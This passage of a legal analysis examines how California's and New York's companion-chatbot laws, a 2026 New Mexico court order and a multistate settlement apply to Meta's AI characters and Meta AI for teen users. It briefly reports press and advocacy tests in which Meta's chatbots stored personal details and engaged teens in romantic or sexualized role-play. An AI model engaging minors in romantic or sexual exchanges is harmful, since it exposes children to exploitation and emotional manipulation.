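The characters easily meet this definition. Whether the assistant does depends largely on the word "capable". The assistant could qualify even if Meta did not design or advertise it as a companion and a particular user does not treat it as one.

Suppose a 15-year-old in Fresno asks Meta AI about quadratic equations on Monday. On Tuesday she writes that nobody sat with her at lunch, and on Wednesday the assistant asks whether lunch went better. Monday's chat looks like tutoring and Wednesday's looks like companionship, but the definition covers the system as a whole. If Meta AI counts as a companion chatbot in Wednesday's chat, it also counts as one in Monday's, and for a classmate who asks only about equations.

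A chatbot has to remember earlier chats to ask Wednesday's question. In 2025, Common Sense Media's testers saw Meta's chatbots store personal details. If an assistant started every chat afresh, its maker would have a good argument that it cannot sustain a relationship. That argument might still fail, because the legislature introduced the last two elements with "including by", so they could be examples of how a chatbot meets social needs rather than requirements.

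The law also has three exclusions, and none fits the assistant well:

- **Business and productivity bots.** The exclusion covers a bot used only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance or analysis of source information. A sneaker shop's automatic replies would probably qualify. An assistant that also chats about a bad day at school would not.
- **Video game bots.** The bot must keep to the game and be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
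- **Stand-alone voice devices.** A smart speaker's assistant is exempt if it does not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions.

The exclusion for voice devices is the most informative. The legislature evidently thought that an ordinary voice assistant might meet the definition without it, but did not exempt assistants that form a bond with the user. The exclusion does not cover Meta AI inside Instagram, which is not a stand-alone device.

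Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that the bill's definition could capture virtual assistants with seemingly innocuous purposes. A court might resist that reading because the word "companion" would then exclude very little, since almost any fluent chatbot can comfort a lonely person. Still, an assistant that remembers its users and talks to them warmly probably meets the definition as written.

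### What the California law requires for minors

SB 243 does not ban minors from using companion chatbots. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI and, during a continuing conversation, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. For users of any age, the company must publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referrals to crisis services.

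These duties fall on whoever makes the chatbot platform available, so Meta cannot pass them to the person who designed a character in AI Studio.

The pause went further than the law required, since Meta could have kept the characters for teens with these safeguards. It also made the definition of a companion chatbot more important, because the assistant is the only Meta chatbot still available to users the company knows are minors. If the assistant does not meet that definition, the duties toward known minors apply to almost nothing at Meta.

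The rule on sexual content is narrow and does not mention romance. A company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a minor or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Meta could argue that a written scene like those in The Wall Street Journal's tests of the assistant does not breach this rule, because it contains no images and can describe sex without telling the teen to have any.

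The word "knows" also limits the law. Meta knows that a user is a minor if the user has given a teen's birthday. It is less clear whether a guess by its age prediction software counts as knowledge, and a teen whom the software misses is not a known minor.

Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees. The law does not specify how to count violations, so ten missed reminders might count as ten violations, worth $10,000, or as one, worth $1,000.

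From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The reports could show how Meta classifies its products. If Meta includes the assistant's referrals, it is treating the assistant as a companion chatbot, at least for reporting. If it includes only the characters' referrals, the figure will be of little use for understanding teens.

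### New York's narrower definition

New York also has a law on AI companions, S-3008C, enacted earlier in 2025 than California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* compares how the two laws define a companion. New York's definition refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start unsolicited prompts. California's is slightly broader because it mentions neither.

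A character that remembers a teen's exam and asks about it unprompted fits New York's description well. The assistant fits less well if it keeps a history but waits for the user to choose the subject. The question about lunch in the Fresno example would bring the assistant closer to New York's definition, because the teen had not raised the subject that day. Meta could move the assistant away from that definition by removing such questions, but California's might still cover it.

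New York's approach is therefore closer to the line Meta drew, since it was mainly characters that took the initiative in the 2025 tests. But a company can change whether either product takes the initiative, regardless of whether the product has a name or a life story.

### The New Mexico verdict and judgment

The New Mexico case against Meta had two phases. A jury heard the claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act between 2 February and 24 March 2026. It found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the state's public nuisance claim without a jury.

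The judge ruled for the state on 6 August, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people, and follow safety orders for five years. The New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) puts the total at $942 million.

Meta had argued that a court can make a polluting factory stop its emissions but cannot close the factory. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. He also accepted its limits and left autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms alone, partly because of the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

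Little of the 67-page ruling concerns chatbots. In paragraph 33, Biedscheid found that the harmful engagement on Meta's platforms includes sexualized exchanges with its chatbots. He cited one witness, Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who testified that adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots to create such exchanges and described the dangers for users under 18. The paragraph does not name a product or estimate how often this happens, so it is better support for the existence of a risk than for how widespread the problem is.

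The order on chatbots comes much later, in paragraphs 157 to 159. Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent considerable time at trial on how teens get around its safety tools. Yet the company "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He considered such misuse foreseeable and imposed two requirements:

1. Meta must stop New Mexico users under 18 from "engaging in romantic or sexualized interactions with Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots".
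2. Meta must stop adult users in the state from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" such an interaction with anyone under 18.

### Which chatbots the order reaches

The order almost certainly covers both products. The assistant is plainly one of Meta's AI chatbots, and the order has no exception for general-purpose tools. Meta might argue that a user-made character belongs to the user, but that argument would be weak because the character runs on Meta's technology inside Meta's apps.

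Unlike California's law, the order does not depend on whether a chatbot counts as a companion. It also covers much more of the behavior that testers found. A scene that stops at a kiss is romantic, so it would breach the order even if it complied with SB 243. Meta's 2025 version of the assistant for teens, which refused only to go beyond kissing, would not have met the order's requirements. The company's July 2026 description of the assistant, which rules out romantic conversations with teens, matches them much better.

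Biedscheid required Meta to "prohibit and prevent" these interactions, so a written policy would not be enough if the chatbot still engaged in them. He did not set an acceptable error rate or define "romantic". A teen who asks how to invite someone to a dance is presumably asking for advice, not having a romantic interaction with the chatbot, but other cases will be less obvious.

The part about adults is harder to apply because it covers discussion. Taken literally, it could stop a father from asking how to talk to his 15-year-old daughter about her boyfriend, or an adult from describing abuse they suffered as a child. Biedscheid probably did not intend that and was more likely targeting sexual role-play and characters like the supposed high school junior that the Journal found.

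This part of the order also helps with teens the age checks miss. If a 14-year-old with an adult birthday on file asks the assistant for a romance between a coach and a middle-school student, the order still forbids the scene because the ban applies to adults too.

The order does not cover emotional attachment without romance. A character could still remember a teen's exam, ask about the class bully and say it had missed their evening chats. Meta could bring the characters back in New Mexico if it kept them from romance and sex. Another paragraph forbids Meta from weakening its protections for teens during the five years, and the state might argue that this rules out bringing the characters back. But that paragraph is among the rules on Teen Accounts, and the judgment does not mention the pause.

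The chatbot paragraphs also do not discuss the First Amendment or Section 230, which could become an issue on appeal. Meta's own model writes the replies, so a Section 230 defense, which relies on the content being someone else's, looks weak. That defense might be slightly stronger for a user-made character, because someone outside Meta chose the personality.

### Territory and the appeal

The chatbot order protects only users in New Mexico. A teen across the state line in El Paso gets nothing from it.

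Biedscheid also limited his safety orders to Facebook and Instagram, excluding WhatsApp because it does not recommend people or content to teens. That reasoning makes sense for contact with predators but has little to do with chatbots. Meta's assistant is also available on WhatsApp, where it can write a romantic scene without recommending anyone. The ruling is unclear on whether the order covers the separate Meta AI app.

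PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported two days after the ruling that Meta had no deadline to introduce the measures and would appeal. The status of the appeal is unclear. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses while an appeal is pending, so an unsuccessful appeal would delay the end of the period but not shorten it.

Meta must file its first progress report by 31 December 2026 unless an appeal pauses the deadline. Biedscheid refused to appoint a child safety monitor, so the state will be largely responsible for finding any chatbot failures and bringing them back to court.

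### Court-ordered age checks

The order on minors works only if Meta recognizes which users are minors. New Mexico had asked for much stronger age verification, but Biedscheid concluded that the federal law on children's online privacy prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13. He also had no power over app stores, phone companies or rival platforms, and thought strict checks at Meta alone would push users to other platforms.

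He adopted measures that Meta had proposed, and called them "far from ideal or sufficient". Several could affect who gets access to the characters:

- Meta must keep improving its age prediction in New Mexico, and must look through profiles, images, posts and comments for signs that a user's stated age is false.
- If Meta believes that someone is under 18 but cannot estimate a precise age, it must treat them as under 18 until they verify their age.
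- Users must have a timely way to appeal an age estimate they think is wrong.

The second measure restricts some users whose age is in doubt. More adults will therefore lose features by mistake, which makes the right to appeal more important. Meta must also ask users it predicts to be under 13 for proof of age, and mark their accounts for deletion if they do not provide it within 30 days.

The wording of the chatbot order is stricter than these checks. Biedscheid referred to "known or estimated" accounts of minors when he dealt with night-time notifications, but the chatbot order refers to users under 18 without that qualification. On a literal reading, Meta would breach the order if its assistant flirted with a 16-year-old whom its software had mistaken for an adult. A court might well hesitate to punish Meta for that after approving imperfect age checks in the same judgment.

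### The multistate settlement

The August 2026 settlement covers far more teens than the New Mexico judgment but appears to do less about chatbots. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) counts four dozen states, the District of Columbia and three territories in the settlement. The parties settled in the second week of a trial involving California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey.

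The dispute was mainly about social media. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a lawsuit over harmful features of Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed a consent judgment that gives Meta six months to make the product changes, PPC Land reported. That gives it until late February 2027.

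None of the main terms in Meta's published summary of the settlement concerns AI chatbots. The summary is weaker evidence than the judgment and its exhibits, which could define app use or messaging in a way that includes the assistant. But the settlement probably doesn't ban companion chatbots or romantic role-play, because Meta was advertising its protections for teens and would probably have mentioned such a ban.

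If so, Meta could restore teens' access to the characters without breaking the settlement.

| Rule | AI characters | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Covered | Probably covered, especially if it remembers users between chats |
| New York's S-3008C | Probably covered if they remember users and raise subjects unprompted | Less clearly covered if it waits for the user to choose the subject |
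| New Mexico's chatbot order | No romance or sex with under-18s | The same, but not on WhatsApp |
| Multistate settlement | No chatbot term in Meta's summary | No chatbot term in Meta's summary, though time limits may apply inside Facebook and Instagram |
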